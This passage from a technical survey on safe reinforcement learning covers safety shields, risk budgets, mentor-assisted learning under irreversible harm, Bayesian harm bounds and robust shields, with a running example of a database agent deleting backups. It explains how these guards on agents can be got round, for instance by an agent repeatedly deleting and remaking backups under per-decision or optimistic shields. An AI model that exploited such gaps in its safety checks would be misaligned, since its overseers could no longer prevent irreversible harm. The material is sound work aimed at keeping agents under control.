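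Exploration can provide some of the liveness that a list of forbidden pairs cannot. Many learning agents pick a random action with some small probability at each step. If that probability never falls to zero, the database agent will eventually try to restore a lost live copy, provided that the shield has kept a backup. This guarantee no longer holds once the designer turns off the random choices.

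### The first shielded learners

Researchers first proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems in general, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted them to reinforcement learning. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second may flow out at any time. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent tries to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way the agent does not know at first.

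The safety game for the tank has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would raise the level from 94 litres to 100 and fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since three seconds without inflow could empty a tank that holds only 3.

Computing a shield took at most two seconds in the tasks for which Alshiekh and colleagues report a time:

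| Task | Time to compute the shield | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid with walls and bombs | 2 s | Faster, no violations |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | 0.6 s | Faster, no violations |
| Car driving around a block | 2 s | Faster, no crashes |
| Water tank | Under 1 s | Same final quality, reached much sooner |

In the 15×9 grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for rejected proposals found the best route. Agents that proposed one action at a time or were penalized settled on worse routes.

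These shields needed little computation because their world models left out so much. The car moves 3 pixels and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees per step, but its shield's only input is which walls are less than 60 pixels away. That is enough because a car heading straight for a wall can turn parallel to it in 12 steps, getting only about 23 pixels closer. In Seaquest, the agent learned from screen images, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. The shield prevented all violations, and the agent scored about as well as without it.

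In the two grids, the world model matched the environment exactly, so these experiments could not show what happens when the model is wrong. By construction, if the environment does something the model rules out, the algorithm counts the game as won and the shield permits every action from then on. Fulton and Platzer's method also lifts its restrictions in this situation, so the two methods are equally unsuitable when harm is irreversible.

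*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* repeats the experiment with a current learning algorithm and a pre-shield. A drone has to deliver a package in a grid of buildings while a second drone flies nearby. The world model treats the second drone as an opponent that tries to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds whatever that drone does. The agent earns a reward for delivering the package, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step. In results averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid the other drone and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but it had many collisions while learning. The shielded agent had none and learned in a fraction of the time, because the shield already handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

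### Shields that allow a little risk

A worst-case shield permits no action in a state where every action carries some risk. It may also forbid nearly every action if the model includes very unlikely failures. Designers can instead limit the probability of harm to ε. They usually count harm only within a horizon of h steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery, because even a very rare failure becomes almost certain if the agent runs for long enough.

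Let x(s, h) be the lowest probability with which any policy reaches an unsafe state from s within h steps. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For every other state it is 0 when h = 0, and otherwise

x(s, h) = min_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1)

This is a dynamic program. It calculates the values for one remaining step, uses them to calculate the values for two, and so on. The time it takes grows linearly with the number of states, actions and steps. The risk of a single state-action pair is the same sum without the minimum:

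risk(s, a) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1)

The shield permits any action whose risk is at most ε. If no action meets the limit, the shield needs a fallback, such as braking, landing or the least risky action available.

Suppose the database's disk now fails in one step out of a hundred. With a backup, the agent can keep the data safe forever, so x is 0. With only a live copy, the best action is to make a backup at once, which fails with probability 0.01. Deleting the backup while a live copy exists therefore carries a risk of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, because the disk can fail during the deletion or while the agent is making the new backup. For any horizon of at least two steps, the risks are:

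| State | Action | Risk | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies | Delete the backup | 0.0199 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Both copies | Anything else | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Backup only | Delete the backup | 1 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Backup only | Anything else | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Live copy only | Make a backup | 0.01 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Live copy only | Anything else | 0.0199 | Forbidden | Allowed |

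With a limit of 0.01, as with the worst-case shield, an agent that starts with a backup can never lose the data. If the agent starts with only a live copy, the limit has the further advantage of making it create a backup immediately.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues published an influential shield for MDPs in 2020, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*. Their shield uses a relative limit, which Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, write as

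δ · risk(s, a) ≤ x(s)

where x(s) is the lowest achievable risk in s, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may at most double the lowest risk. In the database, this permits waiting with only a live copy, since 0.0199 is less than twice 0.01. It never permits deleting the backup, because twice zero is still zero. A relative limit is therefore strict wherever complete safety is possible and lenient where some risk is unavoidable.

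A second drone experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a fixed limit. The drone has to deliver a package between buildings, and at each step the wind pushes it off course with probability 0.05. The horizon is 20 steps, and the shields have limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05:

| Shield | Route the agent learned |
|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings |
| Limit 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls |
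| Limit 0 | All the way around the building |

Lower limits on permitted risk led to fewer crashes in training. The agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 also learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one with no permitted risk. Whether allowing some risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a crash would do, and the reward in a simulation is weak evidence of that.

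### Why permitted risks add up

With a limit of 0.05, the shield lets the database agent delete the backup and make a new one. Both copies then exist again, so the shield makes the same calculation and permits the same deletion. If the agent repeats this cycle 50 times, the disk has 100 chances to destroy the last copy, and the agent loses the data with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Every decision stays within the limit, but each calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, and nothing forces it to do so.

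*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the design choice with a chain of four decisions. At each one, action A is harmless, while action B causes harm with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads on to the next decision. The total risk must not exceed 0.1, so any policy that takes B at most once is acceptable. Suppose an agent takes B whenever the shield lets it, and the database agent likewise deletes and remakes its backup whenever it can, up to 50 times:

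| Design | Rule for B | Risk in the chain | Risk in the database, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per decision | Always allowed | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Budget for the whole run | Allowed once | 0.1 | 0.039, after two cycles |
| No risky actions | Never allowed | 0 | 0 |

The article recommends the limit per decision because it permits every action after which the agent can still meet the specification. A budget for the whole run is harder to compute, and it restricts an agent because of risks it took earlier and survived. Banning risky actions works in the chain but can leave an agent with no permitted action. In the database, every action is risky when the live copy is the only one, so the ban would block even making a backup.

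When harm is irreversible, having survived earlier risks is a poor reason to allow more. The owner of the database cares about the probability that the data still exist at the end, and only the budget and the ban control that probability. Heck and colleagues define a more practical version of the ban, which permits only actions with the lowest achievable risk in the current state. No other rule gives a lower total risk. Under this version, an agent with a live copy and no backup must make a backup, and once it has one, it can do anything except delete the backup.

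Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can perfectly enforce a limit on total risk. Suppose a fair coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each offering a harmless action and one that certainly causes harm, and the total risk may be at most 0.5. A policy that causes harm in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that causes harm in both does not. The shield has only the history of the current run, which includes just one room, so it cannot check what the policy would do in the other. Permitting the harmful action in both rooms lets the unacceptable policy through, while blocking it in either room interferes with an acceptable policy.

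A designer must therefore give up part of the safety or part of the freedom, and Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield gives up part of the safety. It keeps a tally of the extra risk the agent has taken, multiplies each entry by the probability of the history that led to it, and assumes that the agent would have acted safely in every other history. In the database cycle, there is only one surviving history, so the tally is exact and the shield stops the agent after two deletions.

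But suppose every run begins with a request from one of 100 equally likely customers. Each history then has a probability of at most 0.01, so the tally never exceeds 0.01 and stays below the limit of 0.05. The agent may therefore delete and remake the backup forever for every customer, which makes it certain to lose the data eventually. Their pessimistic shield is safe because it assumes the worst about all other histories, but in their experiments it permitted no more than the ban on avoidable risk did.

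A more useful method builds the shield from records of the agent's preferred choices. It starts with the strict ban. For each recorded choice in turn, it calculates the highest total risk that any agent could cause if the shield also permitted that choice, and adds the choice only if that risk stays within the limit. The order matters because a useless choice considered early can use up allowed risk that a useful one needs later.

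The method can also run while the agent is learning. The shield then blocks a new risky choice the first time and may permit it in later runs. The shield must not update in the middle of a run. In the two-room example, a mid-run update would find that the harmful action fits the budget in whichever room came up, so the agent would cause harm every time.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on small models, including a battery-powered device and two drone deliveries. In this table, each entry gives the probability of harm, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. The agents are the ones that pursue reward without regard to safety, and the limit per decision is the amount by which an action may exceed the lowest achievable risk:

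| Model | Limit on total risk | No shield | Limit per decision | Built from records | Ban on avoidable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, 797 states | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.479, 100% | 0.050, 85% | 0, 77% |
| Drone, 1,859 states | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% | 0, 21% |
| Drone, 87,000 states | 0.05 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.050, 26% | 0, 16% |
| Drone, 87,000 states | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% | 0, 16% |

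The per-decision limit often either had no effect or worked like a complete ban. In the last row, the per-decision limit was safer and more permissive than the shield built from records, but the designer could not have relied on this in advance. The shield built from records always stayed within the limit, and it gained the most freedom where the limit was generous.

It also used nearly the whole risk budget in these cases, and every new run gets a new budget. If the same database goes through ten runs with a 5% risk each, its owner loses the data with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A risk budget for irreversible loss therefore has to cover the whole lifetime of whatever it protects.

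### Tools and scale

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, blame missing software for the small number of applications. Their tool Tempest is, as far as they know, the only available one that synthesises shields for probabilistic environments, but until recently its users had to write their own code to connect it to a learning agent. Tempestpy, a new Python library, connects it to Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and environments. The designer supplies:

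- a world model in the language of the model checker PRISM;
- a property, such as reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps;
- a risk limit;
- a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model.

Tempestpy calculates the risk of every state-action pair once, before training, and the designer can derive shields with different limits from the same results. If the translation function returns the wrong state, for example because a camera has misread the scene, the shield applies the wrong rules.

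Pranger and Könighofer also provide a set of grid worlds for which the library generates the PRISM model automatically. In one, the floor is slippery and the agent slides north or south with probability 0.1, possibly into lava. Agents with shield limits of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents, while the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another grid world, an opponent patrols the grid. A shield with a limit of 0 kept the agent from being caught, while the unshielded agent never learned to escape reliably.

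Tempestpy's shields are described as provably enforcing the chosen limit on risk. This guarantee covers the whole run only if the limit is 0. Any higher limit applies to each decision separately, because the shields ignore the risks that an agent has already taken.

The models have to be small, because Tempestpy stores every state separately. Pranger and Könighofer plan to represent large sets of states by formulas instead. Designers can try other methods with MASA-Safe-RL, an open-source library from Goodall and colleagues for experiments with safe learning agents. Researchers are also developing shields that learn the MDP when the environment's probabilities are unknown, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

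Looking up an action in a finished table takes almost no time. Even Heck and colleagues' more complicated shields handled at least 700 queries per second on a single processor core. Shields for continuous inputs can be much slower, because they may have to solve a logical formula at every step. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured this slowdown in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that steer a particle past obstacles. The shield prevented all collisions and replaced only 5% to 11% of the agents' actions, but it made the agents 31 to 40 times slower.

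Without a shield, even the best of these agents were unsafe. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 of them and picked the best five, none of which collided in 100 random trials. A verifier still found inputs on which each of the five would act unsafely, and in further tests without a shield they collided in 0.2% to 0.6% of cases.

Corsi and colleagues propose dividing the possible inputs into regions and proving, before deployment, in which regions the trained network always acts safely. The shield then needs to run only in the others. This saves time for a finished agent, but not for one still learning.

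### Shields for several agents

Two agents can each act safely on their own and still cause harm together. Suppose each agent keeps a copy of the same data on its own server, and at least one copy must survive. Either agent can safely delete its copy as long as the other keeps one, but if both delete at the same time, the data are lost.

A central shield that receives both proposals can permit three of the four combinations of keeping and deleting. Two separate shields that cannot communicate need a rule fixed in advance, for instance that the first agent may never delete. They then permit only two combinations, and the first agent has to keep its copy even when the second keeps its own. But a central shield has to handle every combination of actions. With five actions each, two agents have 25 combinations and ten agents have almost ten million.

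According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, researchers have built both central and separate shields, despite the undecidability results for distributed systems. Tempestpy lets a designer name a group of agents whose actions the shield controls, and it treats all other agents as opponents. That assumption is sensible for unknown agents but too pessimistic for agents with their own shields. Pranger and Könighofer cite a 2025 method for teams of shielded agents, in which the proof for each agent may rely on guarantees about the others. In the two-server example, the second agent's shield could permit deletion because the first agent's shield guarantees that the other copy stays.

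## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

Synthesis needs a world model, and so far somebody has always supplied one. When nobody can, an agent could learn the model by trying actions and recording what happens, but it would then find out that an action destroys the data only after destroying them.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with two environments. In one, the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it gets 0 forever after. In the other, a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, because each action permanently ends its reward in one of them. No algorithm can do well in both, however much computing power it has. The agent needs information that does not come from its own trials, such as a mentor's advice, well-chosen prior beliefs,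 or data collected where mistakes were harmless.

### Why a small average loss is not enough

Learning theorists judge an agent by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. The standard goal is sublinear regret, meaning the total loss grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step goes to zero. An agent can reach this goal by trying everything and gradually settling on what works, if it can recover from every mistake.

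Most proofs that an agent will learn to act well assume that it can recover from its mistakes. Some assume ergodicity, so that the agent can always get back to where it was. Others assume that the agent is reset to a starting state after each episode, or compare it only with policies that start from its current state. Kosoy points out that this last comparison doesn't count earlier disasters against the agent. If a disaster leaves every action earning 0, the best policy also earns 0 from then on, so the agent has no further regret. Many algorithms with such guarantees never stop exploring at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

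Averages also hide how quickly small risks add up. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of destroying the data in each step. Its average loss per step is 0.01, but its chance of getting through 10,000 steps is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Survival can become even less likely in a longer run with a lower average loss. If the risk is 0.1% per step over a million steps, the average loss is a tenth as large, but the chance of survival is about 10⁻⁴³⁵. To survive a long run, the agent has to keep the total risk over all its steps small.

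### Asking a mentor for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make survival over the whole run the objective. In each step t, the agent sees an input xₜ that describes the situation. It then either chooses an action yₜ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μₜ(x, y) be the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all T steps is the product of these values, and the agent's regret is

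R_T = ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

where πᵐ is the mentor's policy. The agent should bring this regret to zero as T grows, while asking in a smaller and smaller share of the steps. It never observes μ, only the mentor's answers. This is realistic, since the owner of a database can see whether the data survived but not how close they came to being lost.

The agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor, who may make mistakes. If the mentor would lose the data in half of all runs, an agent that does the same has no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to deploy the agent at all if there is no mentor who is nearly always safe.

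The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to new situations, because it may never see exactly the same input twice. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization:

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in a similar situation x′, the added risk is at most L times the distance between x and x′. This is a strong assumption for software. Two folders may have names that differ by one character even though one holds a temporary file and the other holds the only backup, so the distance has to reflect what the folders contain rather than how their names are spelled.

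### When asking rarely is fatal

Even with a perfect mentor and local generalization, an agent that rarely asks for help can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, worst-case regret goes to 1. This holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

In the proof, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The interval is divided into many equal sections, each with its own safe action. The other action carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to a small maximum in the middle, as steeply as local generalization allows. The agent can't infer the safe action in one section from the mentor's answer in another.

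Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections then get no answer. The agent has to guess in those sections, and in the worst case it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average, so after about 450,000 of them the agent's chance of survival is roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would have been certain to survive.

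The construction needs many more sections than questions, so that the agent asks nothing in most sections. It also needs far fewer sections than steps, because otherwise the risks are too small to add up to much. Most importantly, the mentor's policy must be able to follow any pattern.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity in two standard ways. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible assignment of two actions to those inputs. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner by choosing inputs one at a time, even though some policy in the class is always right.

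For example, the rules "intervene when the temperature is above c", for every c between 0 and 1, have VC dimension 1. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing temperatures inside the range where c could still lie. The guarantee holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs come from distributions that are not too concentrated in any small region.

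The algorithm has two parts:

1. It gives every policy in an approximation of the class a weight. It sometimes asks the mentor at random and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. In other steps it picks a policy at random according to the weights.
2. Before it follows that policy, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If there is none close enough, it asks.

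The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how much risk each mistake adds. If the agent departs from the mentor's choice 1,000 times and each departure adds a risk of at most one in a million, the total added risk is at most one in a thousand. In the four-state database, with a strict enough check, the agent would only take actions that the mentor had shown it in the same state, so it would delete the backup only if the mentor had done so.

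The agent only needs the distance to the nearest relevant example; it doesn't need to know L or build the representation in which local generalization holds. But some assumption like local generalization is unavoidable. If every departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even for a class with finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs.

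### Earning reward as well as surviving

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent that avoids catastrophe can also earn close to the maximum reward when its actions have lasting effects and it gets only one attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under similar assumptions, the agent can match its mentor.

Regret now compares the agent with the mentor when both start in the same state and each continues from wherever its own actions lead. If the mentor receives a reward of 1 per step forever and the agent enters a trap that gives no reward, the agent's regret grows by 1 in every later step. Sublinear regret therefore does protect against traps here. An agent that falls into such a trap in the first half of a T-step run with probability q has expected regret of at least qT/2, so q must go to zero as T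 grows for regret to be sublinear.

The proof has three stages. The first takes an ordinary learning algorithm that receives the correct action after every step. The second modifies the algorithm to receive the correct action only in randomly chosen steps, then adds the similarity check, as in the earlier paper. The third shows that the resulting algorithm, without further changes, earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

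That last stage works because the agent never observes the risk function μ, so its behaviour cannot depend on μ. The guarantee against catastrophe therefore holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization, including functions unrelated to disasters. The proof chooses functions that measure how far the agent's actions lead it away from the states the mentor would visit. The guarantee keeps the total deviation small, so the agent visits nearly the same states as the mentor, acts nearly the same way there and earns nearly the same reward. The proof also assumes that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, each next state is nearly as likely as it would be after the mentor's own choice.

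Both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. This is sublinear, but only just. Without constant factors, the bound on the number of questions gives:

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, in a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
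| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The numbers are so large because the agent has to ask questions across the whole space of possible situations. An agent that visits only a small part of that space may need far fewer questions, and Plaut and colleagues expect that records of earlier decisions would help. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It requires the agent to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which is an unsolved problem, and to know the current state fully. The result is valuable mainly because it shows that safe learning without resets is possible in principle.

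### Learning which actions an advisor would take

An agent can keep a list of possible worlds and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule instead of measuring similarity. Kosoy's delegative agent starts with finitely many hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and an advisor's policy. At each step, it either acts itself or lets the advisor act.

The agent works in intervals. At the start of each one, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best policy for it. The agent takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis still under consideration, the advisor might take that action in the current state. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. It drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

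In Kosoy's example with the two environments, the agent needs to delegate only once. If the advisor takes action a, the agent can rule out the environment in which a is fatal, because the advisor would never take a there.

Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and takes a best action with at least some small probability ε. The agent can therefore become much better than its advisor, who may take a best action only occasionally, whereas the guarantees based on local generalization ensure only that the agent matches its mentor. Delegation also becomes rare. If the agent plans over a horizon 10,000 times longer, the bound on the number of delegations grows only tenfold, but considering a hundred times more hypotheses raises the bound more than a thousandfold.

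The assumption about the advisor rules out even rare mistakes, which real administrators do make. If the agent learns that its advisor deletes the wrong backup once in 10,000 steps, that action passes the safety check, and the agent may take it whenever its plan calls for it. With a human advisor, the check would also need to consider how often the advisor takes an action. Kosoy's proof covers only environments with finitely many states and requires the true environment and advisor to be among the hypotheses.

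### Pessimism about events without precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the restriction to finitely many states and hypotheses. Its agent considers a countable, possibly infinite set of world models, and the environment may depend on the entire history. The agent keeps models in order from most to least likely until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

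Suppose three models have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new action earns 1 in the first two and 0 in the last, while a familiar action earns 0.5 in all of them. The new action is better on average, earning 0.9. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and takes the new action. With β = 0.95, it considers all three, so the new action's worst case is 0 and the agent prefers the familiar one.

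Such an agent would never try anything new on its own, so it has a mentor. The agent picks a world model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would earn. It lets the mentor act if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it lets the mentor act goes to zero.

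The safety result covers events that nobody has described to the agent. Take any event E that has never happened, such as the loss of both copies. For the true world, consider a nightmare version that is identical until E happens and pays no reward afterwards. As long as E has not happened, both versions predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can make the nightmare less likely relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering it and avoids causing E. Let w_E be the prior probability of the nightmare version. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

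1 − (1 − β)/w_E

This addresses a weakness of lists of prohibitions, which cover only the harms somebody thought of. But if w_E is one in a million and the designer wants 99% certainty, β must be at least 0.99999999, and an agent that takes such unlikely models seriously will also avoid harmless novelties. A log that reaches 1,001 lines for the first time is just as unprecedented as a lost database, so the agent would have to let the mentor write that line.

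The mentor can also take the final step into a disaster that the agent's earlier actions set up. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, but heads gives a higher reward. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Suppose the disaster is that an observer becomes 99% certain the choices are biased. A mentor acting alone would probably never cause this, but with the agent it is certain to happen. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably doesn't take the final step, so the mentor must usually take it, in a situation that the agent's earlier choices created. A mentor who is safe alone may therefore not be safe when sharing control.

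The agent's set of models must contain both the true environment and the nightmare versions. All rewards that actually occur must exceed some positive minimum, so that zero is worse than anything the agent has seen. Cohen and Hutter offer no tractable algorithm except for very simple sets of models. Their results on reward hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

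### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayesian beliefs to check the actions an agent proposes instead of to choose them. The goal is a guardrail that estimates an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action causes harm and rejects the action if the bound is too high. The guardrail needs data about harm, but not a mentor to act on the agent's behalf.

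They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory of the world. Averaging the members' predictions is unsafe, because the member who is right may be in the minority. Following the most worried member is safe but may block everything. The proposed bound lies in between. For data D and a situation and action x, it uses the theory τ that maximises

P(τ | D) · P(harm | x, τ, D)

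Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.0145 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

Theory B has the largest product, so the bound is 0.05. The average prediction is about 0.024, and the most worried member predicts 0.9.

The bound is valid once the true theory has become the most probable one. The chosen theory then has at least as large a product as the true theory but no higher probability, so it must predict at least as much harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory almost surely becomes the most probable eventually if the observations are independent samples from a fixed distribution and the true theory had a positive prior probability. But the designer can't tell from their theorem when this has happened. In the example, if theory C is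 true, the action has a 90% chance of causing harm but the guardrail reports 5%.

An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns also doesn't produce independent samples from a fixed distribution. Bengio and colleagues derive separate bounds for dependent data, but these hold only with a certain probability, and raising that probability makes them looser.

If the true theory is missing from the list, the candidates that best fit the observations gain weight, and these may be wrong about harm. An agent could also reach a state in which the sensors report no harm although harm has occurred. If the prior gives too little weight to a theory that predicts this, the guardrail would approve the action that leads there.

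### Shields computed from samples

Robust shielding returns to synthesis, using a world model learned from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) calculate an interval that very probably contains the true value of each transition probability, instead of a single estimate. These intervals define a robust MDP, in which the agent chooses an action and an imaginary opponent then chooses the least favourable probabilities that the intervals allow. The shield they synthesise from this model works for every combination of values within the intervals.

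To calculate an interval, they sample a state-action pair many times and count how often each next state occurs. The standard Clopper-Pearson method turns each count into an interval with a chosen probability of error. These probabilities add up to at most the total the designer accepts. For example, if the total is 5% and the database has forty transitions, each interval may have a 0.125% chance of being wrong.

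Suppose the disk really fails in one step out of a thousand, and the owner accepts a total risk of 1%. The table shows how often an agent may then delete the backup, if it makes a new one each time:

| Samples | Failures seen | Estimated failure rate | Upper limit of the interval | Deletions allowed by the estimate | Deletions allowed by the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 7.1% | No limit | 0 |
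| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.97% | 5 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 5 | 2 |

After 100 samples without a failure, a shield that uses the estimated failure rate as if it were exact assumes the disk never fails and lets the agent delete the backup any number of times. The robust shield allows no deletion until the data justify it.

This shield limits the total risk of a run. Heck and colleagues used the example of a coin toss between two rooms to show that no shield can enforce such a limit perfectly from the history of the current run alone. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by making the agent divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states before it knows which one will occur. With a total limit of 0.5, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to one room and 0 to the other, and the shield then permits the harmful action only in the first. Every policy the shield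 permits is safe in the robust MDP, and if the calculations are exact, the shield excludes no safe policy.

Samples alone cannot show that an outcome is impossible. In the database, the most important fact is that a disk failure leaves an existing backup intact. Even if no failure destroys the backup in 20,000 samples, the interval still includes a small positive probability that one will, and over an endless run the opponent can use this to destroy the data with certainty. The designer must therefore know either which transitions are possible or a positive lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. If this bound is one in a thousand and the total error is 5%, a pair has to lead to the same state about 8,100 times in a row before the designer can rule out another outcome.

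Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shields in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair and set the overall confidence to 95%:

| Shield | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Known probabilities | Reference | Reference |
| Estimates from samples | Often below the required level with few or moderately many samples | Often high |
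| Intervals, possible transitions known | Always met the required level | Low with few samples, close to the reference with many |
| Intervals, only the minimum probability known | Always met the required level | Similar, but needs more samples before a shield can be built |

With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement, as in the slippery version of Pacman. Producing no shield is right when the data do not support a guarantee, but it leaves the designer without an agent.

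The safety measurements are weaker evidence than the proof because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, with results averaged over three runs. An agent that causes harm in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without causing any.

A confidence of 95% is also low for irreversible harm. There may be a one-in-twenty chance that some interval is wrong, and if one is, the shield may be unsafe in every run and every copy of the agent. Raising the overall confidence in the database model from 95% to 99.9999% takes only about 2.5 times as many samples, if the event never occurs in them and the upper limit on its probability stays the same.

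Obtaining the samples is harder. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume a simulator in which they can try every state-action pair, including the fatal ones, and the guarantee carries over to the real system only if the simulator has the same probabilities. The designer can reduce this dependence by separating the probabilities that ordinary operation reveals from those it does not. A disk's failure rate appears in its maintenance records because, in this model, the rate is the same whatever the agent does. Those records may not show whether an interrupted restore can damage the backup, so someone has to establish that from the storage system's design or test it on disposable copies.

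## Synthesising an agent's program around learned components

A shield can keep an agent safe even if nobody understands how it makes decisions. Designers can also synthesise the agent's own program and prove what it does. Synthesis from temporal logic finds a policy by solving a game, whereas program synthesis searches the programs in a language for one that meets the specification. The specification usually has a precondition Φ(x), which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition Ψ(x, f(x)), which relates each input to the program's output. The program may call learned components for parts of a task that nobody can specify, such as understanding a customer's message.

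### Proposing, checking and correcting

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis is a loop between a generator and a checker:

1. The generator proposes a program that works on every example collected so far.
2. The checker looks for an input on which the program violates the specification.
3. If the checker finds one, it adds this counterexample to the examples and the loop starts again. If it proves that there is none, the program is correct.

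Suppose the database agent has two backups, made on days x and y, and must keep the newer one. It needs a program f(x, y) that returns the day of the newer backup. The specification is

(f = x or f = y) and f ≥ x and f ≥ y

The generator can combine x, y, addition and "if … ≤ … then … else …", and it tries shorter programs first:

| Round | Program | Counterexample | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
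| 1 | x | x = 0, y = 1 | Returns 0, the older backup |
| 2 | y | x = 1, y = 0 | Returns 0, the older backup |
| 3 | x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | Returns 2, a day without a backup |
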